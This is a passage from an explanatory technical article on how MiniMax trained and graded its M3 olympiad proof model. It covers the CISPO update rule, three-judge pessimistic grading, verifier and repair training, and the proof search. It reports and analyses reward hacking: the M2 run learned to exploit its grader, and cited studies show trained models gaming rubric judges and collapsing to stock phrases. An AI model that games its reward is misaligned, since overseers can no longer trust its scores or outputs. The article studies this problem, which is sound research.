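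A threshold also discards some real information. In a group with scores of 6, 6, 6 and 7, the one-point difference may separate a complete proof from three that each have a small gap. The filter must treat this group the same as one with scores of 3, 3, 3 and 4, because their standard deviations are equal.

The pessimistic minimum leaves more groups without a usable difference in scores. Suppose the pass-or-fail judges from the earlier example grade a policy that is right once in ten tries and writes eight proofs per group. About 92% of groups contain both a pass and a fail with one judge, but only about 49% do with three. With a perfect grader, 57% would, so most of the lost groups contained only wrong proofs, but MiniMax still spends compute generating and grading them.

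### How CISPO changes the model

The advantage determines whether training should make a proof more or less likely, and the rest of the learning rule sets how much each token contributes to that change. MiniMax uses CISPO (Clipped IS-weight Policy Optimization, where IS stands for importance sampling). The company introduced this rule in *MiniMax-M1* (2025), its report on an earlier reasoning model, and kept it for M2 and M3.

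Writing long answers is expensive, so the algorithm uses each batch for several updates. In the M1 work there were 16. After the first update, the policy is no longer quite the model that wrote the answers. An *importance weight* for each token corrects for this:

r_it = π_θ(o_it) / π_old(o_it)

Here o_it is token *t* in proof *i*, and θ stands for the model's current parameters. The bottom of the fraction is the probability the model assigned to this token when it wrote the proof. The top is the probability the updated model assigns to it now. Both take into account the problem and the earlier tokens in the proof. If the probability has gone from 2% to 3%, the weight is 1.5.

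Large weights can make training unstable. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method whose clipping GRPO adopted, limits their effect by maximising the smaller of two quantities for each token:

min(r_it × A_i, clip(r_it, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A_i)

The clip function raises any weight below 1 − ε to 1 − ε and lowers any weight above 1 + ε to 1 + ε, where ε is a margin the developers choose. If ε is 0.2 and the advantage is positive, the whole expression stops growing once the weight passes 1.2. Increasing the token's probability further then brings no benefit, so the token no longer contributes to the update.

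This affects rare tokens most. A token that starts at a probability of 90% can't exceed a weight of 1.11, because probabilities stop at 100%, but one that starts at 2% reaches the limit at just 2.4%. MiniMax found that PPO-style clipping was removing words such as "However", "Recheck" and "Wait" after the first update. These words often mark where a model reconsiders its reasoning, and losing them made it harder for the M1 model to learn to reason at length.

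CISPO limits the weight but keeps the token. With r̂_it for the clipped weight, it maximises this objective, averaged over the training problems:

(1/N) × Σ_i Σ_t sg(r̂_it) × A_i × log π_θ(o_it)

The two sums run over every proof in the group and every token in each proof, and N is the total number of tokens in the group. The last factor is the logarithm of the token's current probability. Raising the objective therefore raises the probability of tokens in proofs with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens in proofs with a negative one. "sg" stands for "stop gradient", which means the clipped weight is treated as a fixed number when computing the change to the parameters. A token whose weight has been clipped still contributes to that change, because its log-probability stays in the objective.

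In the "Wait" example, a weight of 1.5 becomes 1.2, and the token still contributes at that weight. The published formula also allows a lower limit, but in the M1 experiments MiniMax set it so loosely that only the upper limit mattered. Clipping introduces a small bias, which MiniMax accepted in exchange for more stable training that uses every token.

M1's version doesn't penalize the model for drifting away from the original, unlike PPO as MiniMax presents it. Such a penalty can slow a drift in style like the one in the M2 run, so training without it depends more on the grader.

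In MiniMax's own test, CISPO matched DAPO's score on a qualifying contest for the USAMO after half as many training steps. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) also found that CISPO reached clearly higher performance than DAPO, and adopted it after a close comparison with a third method, GSPO. MiniMax's test used numerical answers that a program can check, so it is only weak evidence about CISPO's performance with AI judges. If a judge gives inaccurate rewards, CISPO may efficiently train the model on those too.

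### The training problems

Most of the training problems come from public olympiad-style material online, which matters later for judging whether M3 had seen its test problems before. For each problem, Chen and colleagues record the statement, a complete reference solution, the field of mathematics, the main solving technique and a rubric. People wrote the reference solutions, usually in forum comments.

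The team then removed problems that were too easy for M2.7, an earlier MiniMax model. If the policy can already prove a result every time, all its attempts get high scores and it learns little from the group. A problem that the policy never solves tends to produce a group of zeros, which the spread filter discards.

Next, the team balanced the problems by field so that a plentiful subject such as algebra could not dominate the training. They also limited the share of the most common techniques while keeping many rare ones. They left some imbalance in both because real contests are uneven too.

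A difficulty filter can't distinguish a hard problem from a faulty one. The M2 run included a tiling problem without its picture. When a model fails to solve such a problem, the problem looks difficult, so the filter would tend to keep it. MiniMax may have caught some of these problems while cleaning the data.

Mistakes in the reference solutions are harder to contain, because the rubrics derive from them. A wrong reference can lead both rubric judges to reject a correct proof, and the pessimistic minimum then guarantees a low reward. If a wrong proof agrees with the reference, only the judge without a rubric is likely to reject it. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, a widely used collection of marked steps from mathematical solutions. That figure doesn't apply to MiniMax's forum solutions, but it shows that errors can be common even in material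 prepared for training. In one study they survey, rechecking the labels was the only remedy that worked.

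## Is a stricter grader enough to stop the gaming?

MiniMax designed M3's grader on the principle that a verifier used as a reward should first avoid false positives and only then aim for accuracy. The principle is plausible, but Chen and colleagues don't test it directly. That would mean training the same model twice on the same problems, once with the lowest of the three judges' scores as the reward and once with their average, and having mathematicians mark the resulting proofs. The available evidence is M3's own results and outside studies that each test part of the claim.

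### What M3's results show

Chen and colleagues publish training curves for M3's Proof Expert, but by their own standard a rising score is weak evidence that the gaming has stopped. The M2 run's metrics also looked healthy for several hundred steps while the model was learning to exploit its grader. The team built its dashboard because of this problem, yet it shows dashboard charts only for M2. Tracking the length, templates and opening words of M3's proofs would have taken little effort. Steady values throughout training would have been good evidence that the new grader works.

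The expert review of M3's submitted olympiad proofs is more informative. Nine of the twelve proofs had full marks, and the experts found all nine complete and correct. Chen and colleagues say this confirms that the grader gives few false positives, as intended. But nine proofs is a small sample. Even if a quarter of M3's full-mark proofs were wrong, all nine would be correct about 7.5% of the time. M3 also checked and repaired many candidates before submitting these proofs, so the review is evidence about the whole system more than about the training reward.

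The team also didn't remove one layer of the grader at a time to see which ones matter. M3 is a different base model from M2, and its grader changed in several ways at once. If the hacking did stop, any of these changes could be the reason.

Chen and colleagues also cite the four hacked M2 proofs, all of which a second judge rejected. But they chose these examples because the two judges disagreed, so the examples could not include a wrong proof that both judges accepted. Extra judges may fail to stop that kind of proof.

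### Flaws that no judge notices

Taking the lowest score does guarantee that the combined false-positive rate is no higher than that of the strictest judge. How much lower it gets depends on whether the judges miss the same errors. Three independent judges that each pass 20% of wrong proofs would together pass only 0.8%. Suppose instead that half of that 20% comes from flaws that none of them can see. Then 10% of wrong proofs always get through. Each judge passes one in nine of the remaining 90%, so the share that gets past all three is

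0.10 + 0.90 × (1/9)³ ≈ 0.101

A hundred judges with the same blind spot would still pass 10%.

This removes most of the benefit of the strict rule. If 10 of 100 attempts are right, the three judges pass about 7 right proofs and 9 wrong ones, whereas independent judges would pass fewer than 1 wrong one. The average difference in advantage between a right and a wrong proof is about 1.6 with one judge, 1.7 with these three, and 2.7 with three independent judges. The strict rule still rejects about 27% of right proofs.

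Real judges do share errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine AI judges were all wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The number of independent judges that a panel is worth can be estimated as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where *n* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With a correlation of 0.39, the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Three judges with the same correlation would be worth about 1.7.

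MiniMax tries to keep its judges different by using two models and giving only two of the three judges a rubric. This probably reduces shared errors without eliminating them. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided only as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and shared errors remained across different model families and prompt styles. Two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training had error correlations of 0.36–0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Neither study used olympiad proofs, and the correlation between pairs of judges doesn't measure how often all of them pass the same wrong proof.

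Proofs provide some evidence too. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, the NVIDIA-led team asked GPT-5 to judge 48 attempts at two hard USAMO problems. All 48 were written by a much weaker model and had critical errors, but GPT-5 passed 7 of them. Some flawed attempts still passed when GPT-5 was given a reference solution, and when the team took a majority vote over five judgements. Requiring all five judgements to be favourable might have caught more, but the team doesn't report that test.

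Shared errors are also hard to detect. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that judges' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the judges make. If three judges give 7 points to a proof that deserves 2, their scores match those of three accurate judges grading a proof that deserves 7. Disagreement between judges is a useful sign of uncertainty, as Chen and colleagues treat it, but agreement doesn't show that a grade is right.

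Finding shared errors therefore requires an outside check. Adding one stronger judge isn't enough, because its mistakes would look like mistakes shared by the whole panel. Afrin and Shihab suggest two checks that work in different ways, such as an exact verifier and a separate AI judge. They also give an upper limit on how much the score overstates a candidate's quality when a system picks the candidate with the highest average score from a panel. This limit grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates, so going from 10 candidates to 1,000 raises the part due to search by a factor of about 1.7.

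Researchers saw this problem in reward models before they used AI judges for proofs. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* recommended taking the lowest score from several reward models, because this works as long as at least one of them doesn't overrate the answer. Two months later, *Helping or Herding?* (2023) used human preferences instead of synthetic labels and found that ensembles did not prevent several real reward hacks.

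Later theory helps explain why. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise, and defines hacking as training that increases the bias. Averaging many judges' scores removes the noise and any bias peculiar to one judge. According to *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), a model trained on such an average is optimised for any bias the judges share. Using the lowest score instead of the average has the same weakness if every judge overrates the same kind of proof.

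### Rejecting more proofs without judging better

A low false-positive rate is not enough, because a grader that rejects everything has no false positives. The proofs a grader accepts must also be more likely to be right. The NVIDIA-led team's main training experiment shows how a grader can meet one of these goals without the other.

The team used reinforcement learning to train a 30-billion-parameter judge on about 3,000 proofs that people had marked correct or incorrect, then tested it on 204 contest proofs and on solutions to 19 hard problems with numerical answers. For each of these 19 problems, half of the solutions had the right answer.

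| What the team measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted proofs that were correct | 23% | 54% |
| Correct proofs that the judge accepted | almost 100% | 95% |
| Accepted solutions with the right answer | 60% | 63% |
| Solutions with the right answer that the judge accepted | 67% | 17% |

On the contest proofs, this is a large improvement. On the numerical problems, the figures imply that the judge went from accepting about 44% of wrong answers to about 10%, but it also accepted far fewer right answers, and the answers it accepted were hardly more likely to be right than before. The difference between its acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, which earlier theory linked to how well a model can learn, fell from 0.23 to 0.07.

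Some of the new rejections may have been correct, because a bad argument can still reach the right answer. But a team that tracked only false positives could mistake stricter grading for better mathematical judgement.

Strictness worked better with a more capable judge. When the team told a 120-billion-parameter model to accept a proof only if every step was rigorously justified, 94% of the contest proofs it accepted were correct, compared with 46% under a more lenient prompt. But the share of correct proofs it accepted fell from 99% to 45%. That trade-off could be good for training if the model being trained writes enough correct proofs.

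Splitting a proof into steps and requiring every step to pass had a similar effect on another set of proofs. Of the proofs the judge accepted, 89% were correct, up from 74%, but it accepted 36% of the correct proofs, down from 79%. Overall accuracy fell from 89% to 85%.

*Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest support for strict checking. Its method runs several checks on a proof and rejects it if any of them finds an error. The best version checks the whole proof first, then smaller and smaller parts. With GPT-5-mini on 1,000 human-graded solutions, this raised the share of wrong proofs caught from about 66% to 82%, while the share of correct proofs accepted fell only from 92% to 85%. In a separate comparison, majority voting made almost no difference. Huang and colleagues explain that a single check often misses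 an error, but the errors a capable model reports are usually well founded.

They also reviewed proofs that the method rejected but human graders had marked as correct. Of 20 such rejections by GPT-5, 9 identified critical errors that the graders had missed, 9 concerned minor errors, and 2 were nonsense. With a much smaller model, 18 of 20 were nonsense. A strict grader with strong judges may therefore reject fewer good proofs than the benchmark figures suggest. This supports the approach of MiniMax, which used frontier models to grade M3's training proofs.

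Huang and colleagues then used the checks to guide Gemini 3 Pro as it revised its solutions to the 2025 IMO problems. It scored 13 out of 42 without the checks, 17 when the same model checked the whole proof 12 times, and 22 with checks of progressively smaller parts. The last method also used fewer tokens than the 12 whole-proof checks. The test covered only six problems, and Problem 3 alone accounts for a gain of 7 points. Still, the results suggest that checking a proof more closely can help more than adding judges who all read it the same way.

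More checks don't always make a better grader. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) notes that if every check must accept a proof, extra checks can only add rejections. They catch more wrong proofs but also tend to reject more correct ones, so the right number of checks depends on which mistake is worse.

### Graders under pressure from training

Tests on a fixed set of proofs don't show what happens when a model learns from the grader's scores. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied this with medical and scientific questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with either a weak or a strong AI grader and checked the results with a panel of three frontier models. Every 25 training steps, they calculated the share of rubric items the training grader had newly credited that all three panel models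 rejected.

With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on scientific ones, with no upward trend. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak grader eventually lost a quarter of its improvement, while the model trained with the strong grader kept improving. A better grader can therefore stop the exploitation from growing without eliminating it.

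But the strong grader made fewer false positives and fewer false negatives than the weak one. The experiment therefore supports using more accurate graders. It doesn't show whether MiniMax is right to accept more false negatives in exchange for fewer false positives.

The two graders also made each type of mistake in nearly the same proportions, though the weak one gave about seven times as many undeserved credits. In about 35% of these cases, the grader gave credit for something the answer had left out. MiniMax calls this ghostwriting when it happens with proofs. If rubric judges tend to share this weakness, adding a second judge may not help much.

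A rubric can also favour worse answers even when the grader applies it correctly. In the medical run with the strong grader, frontier judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they did not. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise. Over 90% of the rubric weight that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed rewarded answers for including something, and little of it penalised errors. This is a good argument for MiniMax's third judge, which looks for errors without a rubric and can lower the reward by itself.

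A grader can also become harder to game without becoming stricter. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the training system randomly leaves out part of each rubric at every step, so the model can't rely on being graded on the same items each time. Leaving out 30–50% worked best. It raised the scores given by a stronger judge by up to 3% on one benchmark and 7% on another, and it narrowed the gap between that judge's scores and the training judge's.

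Gupta and Joshi cite programming experiments that come closer to testing MiniMax's principle. The experiments compared two faulty graders that, in theory, provided equally strong learning signals. The model scored 16.0 when most of the grader's errors were false negatives, 14.6 when most were false positives, and 20.8 with an accurate grader. Both kinds of error lowered the score, but false positives did more harm, as MiniMax would predict. These errors were random, so the model couldn't learn to trigger them. The difference could be much larger when a model can learn to trigger the errors. In another study in the survey, 94% of a model's outputs turned into the words "Thought Process:" because its AI judge accepted them.

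A grader that works well at first may also become less accurate as the model improves. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier without reference answers that caught 68% of wrong answers from a weaker model but only 17% from a stronger one. Three independent judges with those rates would all pass about 3% of the weaker model's wrong answers and 57% of the stronger model's. MiniMax would need to keep measuring its judges' errors during training to rule out such a decline.

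### What the strict rule costs

Chen and colleagues accept that their rule rejects more correct proofs. They argue that the model can learn to reproduce a false positive, while a false negative usually discards only one of many candidates. In the company's account, they add that the model should have little room to raise its reward in unintended ways.

The defence works best if the rejections are random, because another correct proof may then pass. It is weaker if the judges consistently reject an unusual method. Suppose a group contains two wrong proofs, a standard correct proof and an unusual correct proof, and only the standard one passes, with 7 points. The unusual proof gets an advantage of −0.58, the same as the wrong ones, so training discourages a valid method. Two of MiniMax's three judges use a rubric based on a reference solution, and either one can cause this even if the judge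 without a rubric accepts the proof.

False negatives may also be most common on the hardest problems, where correct proofs are most valuable. The verifier that Gupta and Joshi describe rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. In another study they cite, fixing false negatives in the training rewards raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5. M3's results include a milder example, from Problem 3 of the 2026 USAMO. One judge gave the best proof 7 points and another gave it 6, calling for more justification of one step, so the score under the strict rule was 6.

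Chen and colleagues think the rule also affected how M3 writes. They describe its proofs of Problems 1, 4 and 5 of the 2025 IMO as correct but long, with exhaustive case analysis that misses the problems' essential structure. In their view, a model learns to argue in the most defensible way when it gets little credit for anything a judge might doubt.

Problem 1 is about covering a triangular grid of points with lines. A line is "sunny" if it isn't parallel to any side of the triangle. The smallest case has six points, three along each side. M3 had to show that three lines can't cover them if exactly two of the lines are sunny. It checked six possible positions of the third line, using two tables of slopes, and handled three more by symmetry.

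A shorter argument needs only two cases. The third line must be parallel to a side of the triangle. If it doesn't lie along that side, it misses all three points there, and the two sunny lines can cover only two of them because each crosses the side at most once. If it does, the other three points form a smaller triangle. Any line through two of those points is parallel to a side of the original triangle, so it isn't sunny. The two sunny lines therefore cover at most two of the three points.

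M3's longer version also falsely states that any three of the six points that lie in a line must be on one particular side, when each of the other two sides also has three points. The mistake is easy to fix, since a sunny line still can't cover more than two points, but the experts counted this proof as complete and correct.

The strict reward may not have caused this style. Chen and colleagues don't compare M3 with a model trained on average scores, and the search could have had a similar effect by repeatedly adding detail to answer objections. The three proofs they describe came from rounds 7, 10 and 7 of the search. The style hardly matters in a contest, because a long proof by cases can earn the same 7 points as a short one.

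## How does the model learn to find errors and repair them?

The Verifier Expert learned to find errors, and the Fixer Expert learned to repair them. Both learned from critiques that the judges wrote during the Proof Expert's training, so neither required new human annotation.

M3 needs its own error finder because the search on a new problem can involve up to 448 gradings, and the outside judges are too slow for that. Chen and colleagues say M3 takes hundreds of milliseconds per grading. That is probably an average over many proofs graded in parallel, since the model has to write out its analysis each time.

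### A critique before a verdict

The Verifier Expert first writes a step-by-step assessment of the proof. It then lists the errors, or writes "none", and ends with one of four verdicts: "no errors", "minor gaps", "has errors" or "fundamentally wrong". For the M2 model's attempt at the coin problem, a good error list would include the failure to give a route to the target and the false inference that a target must be reachable if no obstacle turns up.

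MiniMax considered simpler tasks, such as predicting a score from 0 to 7 or only choosing a verdict. It rejected them because a model can often guess a score or verdict from surface features of the text without finding where the argument fails. A score alone is also little help to a model that has to repair the proof. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) warn that a verifier can earn full reward for the right score even if it invents the errors it reports. When they added a check on the critiques, their average quality rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the scores became no more accurate.

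Chen and colleagues also argue that the verdict cannot disagree with the error list because it follows from it, but a language model can list a serious error and still write "no errors". The list alone also doesn't determine whether a gap is minor. In *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), the verifier labels each step of a proof as correct or incorrect, and it gets no reward if its verdict contradicts those labels. MiniMax describes no such rule.

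### Labels from the harshest judge

For each training proof, MiniMax kept the critique and verdict of the judge that gave the lowest score. The Verifier Expert therefore learns the same standard used to train the Proof Expert. MiniMax kept all proofs of a problem in the same part of the data, so the model was not tested on proofs of problems it had seen in training. It also balanced the four verdicts, because "no errors" and "has errors" made up about 65% of the original data.

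The harshest judge is sometimes wrong. In the earlier example, three independent judges together reject about 27% of correct proofs, and each of these proofs gets a label describing an error that doesn't exist. These false labels make up about a fifth of all labels that report a flaw if half of the attempts at a problem are correct, and about 71% if nine in ten are. MiniMax removed problems that were too easy for M2.7, but more problems become easy as the Proof Expert improves.

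The independent judge in the M2 run falsely claimed that 9 is not an unlucky number. If a label included that claim, the Verifier Expert would earn reward for repeating the mistake.

Keeping only one critique also loses some real errors. Suppose one judge notices a missing case and scores the proof 1, while another notices a division by zero and scores it 2. Only the missing case goes into the label, so the model gets no credit for finding the division by zero.

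Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues obtain their labels from Lean instead. Anthropic's Claude models write each step of a proof in both English and Lean, without seeing whether the Lean version works. The first step that fails in Lean, and every step after it, is labelled "incorrect", unless another model call attributes the failure to the code rather than the mathematics. This produces 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 labelled steps. Lean checks the code exactly, but a correct English step can come with faulty code, and the labels still contain many mistakes. An AI judge reviewed 30 flagged steps from each of the two most common classes of mathematical error and considered 13 of the 30 sound in each class.

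### What the reward pays for

MiniMax trained the Verifier Expert by reinforcement learning with this reward:

R = 0.7 × R_error + 0.3 × R_verdict

R_error measures how well the model's list of errors matches the list in the label. A frontier model assigns this score, giving half the credit for pointing to the right step and half for describing the right kind of failure. R_verdict is 1 if the model's verdict matches the label, 0.5 if it is one step away on the four-point scale, and 0 otherwise.

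Suppose the label is "has errors". If the model answers "minor gaps" and points to the right step but describes the wrong failure, it earns 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.5.

A model that always answered "no errors" with an empty list would earn 1 on the proofs labelled "no errors", if an empty list counts as a full match on a correct proof. It would earn 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 on those labelled "minor gaps" and nothing on the rest. On data balanced over the four verdicts, its average would be (1 + 0.15 + 0 + 0)/4, or about 0.29. A model that always chose the right verdict but invented every error would average (1 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3)/4, or about 0.48. More than half of the possible reward therefore depends on finding the errors that the judge found.

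When the model is unsure, the formula can favor passing a proof that is probably wrong, which runs against MiniMax's aim of avoiding false positives. Suppose the model thinks a proof has a 40% chance of being correct and a 60% chance of having errors. Answering "no errors" earns 0.4 on average. If the model instead answers "has errors" and names the most suspicious step, and that step would match the judge's error in 30% of flawed proofs, the expected reward is 0.6 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.31. The search partly makes up for this bias by grading each proof four times and keeping the lowest score. A larger penalty for a wrong "no errors" would address it directly.

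Chen and colleagues also don't say whether listing extra errors lowers R_error. If it doesn't, a model could raise its score by listing every objection it can think of. The score also depends heavily on how strictly the matching model compares two descriptions. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* includes a prompt for a similar comparison against errors found by expert referees. The prompt instructs the matching model to reduce each known error to its essential defect, such as the exact false statement or the missing condition, before looking for a match.

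### How accurate are trained verifiers?

Chen and colleagues report no comparison between the Verifier Expert and human markers. Such a test can be small. *QED-Nano* (2026), a paper on a small proof-writing model, used 438 human-marked solutions to 22 problems to help choose a grader before training.

The most useful comparison is *ProofVerifier*, in which Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewarded their verifiers only for the final verdict, correct or incorrect, which is close to the approach MiniMax rejected. To label the training proofs, they collected five judgements of each from three AI models and kept only the unanimous cases. People then checked samples from 30 batches, each with its own source of problems, writing model and prompting method. The team discarded 12 batches, and in the other 18 the human and AI labels agreed 94.3% of the time on average. The final training set had 20,904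 examples. The checks took less than 100 hours, compared with an estimated 1,200 hours or more to mark everything by hand.

The team tested the verifiers on 238 proofs, each marked by two people:

| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 71.6% | 76.8% |
| 14 billion | 71.9% | 79.0% |
| 32 billion | 72.5% | 82.4% |

GPT-5-mini scored 74.6%, and a verifier that accepted everything would score 59%. Overall accuracy doesn't show how often the smallest model accepted wrong proofs. A breakdown by type of error implies that it accepted about 43% of them after training, down from 56%. It accepted about 90% of right proofs both before and after, so all of its improvement came from rejecting more wrong ones.

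Training on verdicts alone also caused the kind of trouble MiniMax expected. A critique full of repeated phrases or abrupt conclusions could earn the full reward if its verdict was right. Once such critiques began to appear, the model's output often degenerated within 5–10 training steps. Yang and colleagues solved this by using another AI model to withhold the reward from malformed critiques. In one sample, it flagged only 0.6–2.0% of critiques. Verdict-only training can therefore produce a better verifier, but this filter doesn't check whether the errors a critique reports are real, only how the critique reads.

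Yang and colleagues also tried training their verifier to copy critiques by stronger models, but this made its reasoning worse. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, had more success with copying. They trained NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra on 414,890 examples, of which 236,360 were gradings of proofs. They tested it on 300 proofs, counting a proof as accepted only if the model judged it correct all eight times. The share of wrong proofs it accepted fell from 31.6% to 4.5%, but the share of right proofs it rejected rose from 22.8% to 69.1%. After training, a right proof was about 7 times as likely to pass as a wrong one, up from about 2.4 times. A jury of three AI models decided which proofs were right, so the test cannot reveal errors that the jury also missed.

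Learning to solve problems doesn't automatically teach a model to check proofs. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on problems with numerical answers, and its accuracy on them rose from 30.0% to 47.5%. But its ability to check proofs stayed the same on their own benchmark and fell on four others. This supports MiniMax's decision to train error-finding separately.

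The same model did improve after training on the Lean-based labels. On human-graded olympiad proofs, its average accuracy over correct and incorrect proofs rose from 53.8% to 66.4%, where guessing would give 50%. But it was still little help in choosing a proof. When it chose one from 16 candidates, it picked a correct proof 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice.

### Learning to repair

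Each training case for the Fixer Expert consists of a problem, a flawed proof from the Proof Expert's training run and a critique of that proof. The Proof Expert writes several repairs, and the four-layer grader checks each one. MiniMax then fine-tunes the Proof Expert on the successful repairs, training it to reproduce them from the same three inputs. This method is called rejection sampling because it discards the failed repairs.

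For example, a good repair of the unlucky-numbers proof would limit the false claim about odd squares to the squares of odd primes and add the missing calculation.

Chen and colleagues want a correction to address every error listed in the critique and no others, so the critique limits how good the repair can be. A repair that followed this rule would leave in the false claim about odd squares if the critique missed it, and would remove a true statement if the critique included the false objection about 9.

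Chen and colleagues write in the paper that they keep a repair only if the grader's verdict is "no errors", and they stress that partial improvement isn't enough. In the company's blog post, they say they also keep repairs with the verdict "minor gaps". The looser rule would supply more training examples, especially for hard problems, but it would also train the model to leave gaps.

A new proof can pass the filter even if the critique didn't help. The filter is meant to guarantee that every example is a successful repair, but the grader checks whether the new proof is correct, not whether it builds on the old one, so the model could ignore the flawed proof and start again. If it can solve a problem from scratch once in ten tries, there is a 57% chance that at least one of eight fresh attempts will be correct. Comparing the success rate with and without the critique would show how much of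 the Fixer Expert's skill is repair.

Wrong proofs can also get through the filter, mainly on hard problems. Suppose only one repair in 100 is right, and the grader passes 73% of right proofs and 0.8% of wrong ones, as three independent judges would in the earlier example. Slightly more than half of the repairs it keeps are then wrong. If the judges instead make the same mistakes and let 10% of wrong proofs through, more than 90% of the kept repairs are wrong. Fine-tuning trains the model to imitate every kept repair, with no low-scoring examples to counteract the wrong ones.

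Chen and colleagues do not report the share of repairs that succeed or the number of training examples. For comparison, Moshkov and colleagues trained Nemotron on data that includes 67,971 examples of repair.

### Three skills in one model

Chen and colleagues don't explain in the paper how MiniMax merged the three experts into M3. In the blog post, they mention a "final merged training", which could mean combining the experts' parameters, training one model on all their outputs, or both.

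A common way to combine parameters is to start with the original model and add the changes that each expert's training made:

merged = original + λ₁ × (expert 1 − original) + λ₂ × (expert 2 − original) + …

The developers choose the weights λ. Changes that help one skill may harm another. MiniMax's Verifier Expert started from the base version of M3, but its Fixer Expert started from the Proof Expert, so adding all the changes at full strength would count much of the proof-writing training twice.

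Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SMAT*, warn that ordinary expert training doesn't guarantee good performance after merging. *Accordion* (2026) compares combined models with the separate experts in each field and shows that a loss isn't inevitable. Giving more weight to the changes from the code and mathematics experts improved the mathematics result by 3.99 percentage points over equal weights. After further training, the combined model beat the mathematics expert by 1.37 points and the code expert by 2.04. Chen and colleagues publish no such comparison for M3, although their search can use a separate model for each role. Running the search once with the three experts and once with the merged model would measure any performance lost in merging.

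The MaxProof paper argues that the three skills fit together because they all come from the same grader. They therefore also share its blind spots. If the grader's judges all miss some kind of flaw, proofs with that flaw earn a high reward, are labelled "no errors" in the Verifier Expert's data and pass the filter for repairs.

It is also unclear how M3 turns a verdict into the score that the search uses to rank proofs. The search stops when two proofs reach "no errors" (in the blog post) or 7 out of 7 (in the paper), which are presumably equivalent. Chen and colleagues give no scores for the other verdicts. A grader in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) uses four similar labels, worth 7, 6, 1 and 0 points. The best scores MiniMax reports during its searches include 0, 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7, which is too many for a fixed conversion from four verdicts. Either M3 also produces a score, or these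 numbers come from the outside models that graded the contests. With only the verdicts, the search couldn't rank two proofs marked "has errors" by how close they were to being right.

The verifier prompt that Chen and colleagues print for the search has a place for a reference solution. New contest problems don't come with one, and they also don't explain what the system puts there. A verifier given a solution might have an easier task, though the QED-Nano team found that adding a reference solution to the marking scheme made its grader slightly worse.

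## How does the search arrive at one final proof?

In the search, the merged M3 writes proofs, checks them, revises them and compares them in pairs. Chen and colleagues describe training it for the first three tasks but not for comparing proofs, although these comparisons determine which proof the system submits.

For each problem, the search runs as follows:

1. M3 writes 32 proofs independently, all from the same prompt.
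2. M3 checks each proof four times. The lowest of the four scores becomes the proof's *fitness*, and the system keeps the critique that came with it.
3. M3 sums up each proof in a sentence that gives its approach and its main fault. The proof then goes into the *archive* with its fitness, critique and summary.
4. If two proofs in the archive have perfect fitness, the search goes straight to step 7.
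5. Otherwise, the system picks four parents, which are the fittest proofs that are neither perfect nor too similar to each other.
6. M3 revises each parent in two ways, called PATCH and REWRITE. The eight new proofs go through the same checks and join the archive. Steps 4 to 6 make up one round, and the search returns to step 4 until it has completed ten rounds.
7. The four fittest proofs enter a knockout. M3 votes three times on each pair, the majority decides, and the system submits the overall winner.

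### Starting with many proofs

The 32 proofs differ because M3 chooses each token partly at random, with likelier tokens coming up more often. For the same reason, four checks of one proof can give different results.

If M3 solves a problem once in 20 tries on average, 32 tries have about an 81% chance of including at least one correct proof. If it succeeds once in 100 tries, the chance is about 28%. If it never finds the key idea, more tries don't help. Chen and colleagues take this approach from work on repeated sampling, including *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) by Brown, Juravsky and colleagues.

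Choosing among the attempts is harder for proofs than for numerical answers. When a problem has a numerical answer, a system can submit its most common answer. This doesn't work for proofs, because two correct proofs rarely have the same wording and many wrong proofs reach the right conclusion.

The search also can't calculate which sentences of a failed proof to change, so it has to rely on scores and critiques. During training, by contrast, calculus gives the direction in which to adjust each of the model's parameters.

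### Taking the lowest of four scores

The search uses the same pessimistic rule as the training reward, so it can also underrate correct proofs. If four independent checks each passed 90% of correct proofs, about a third of correct proofs would get a lower score and a critique describing a nonexistent error.

Chen and colleagues accept this drawback to avoid false positives, which can make a flawed proof a parent and misdirect the search. A hopeless proof with a score of 6 can be a parent in every round and account for a quarter of the new proofs each time. If it scores 7, it can't be a parent, because the system never revises a proof that M3 has rated perfect. Chen and colleagues think such a revision is more likely to do harm than good. But the proof then counts towards stopping the search and is likely to reach the knockout.

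### Choosing four different parents

The system does not choose two proofs as parents if they share a long opening passage. A PATCH revision keeps most of its parent's text, so without this rule, one good proof and three light revisions of it could take all four parent places.

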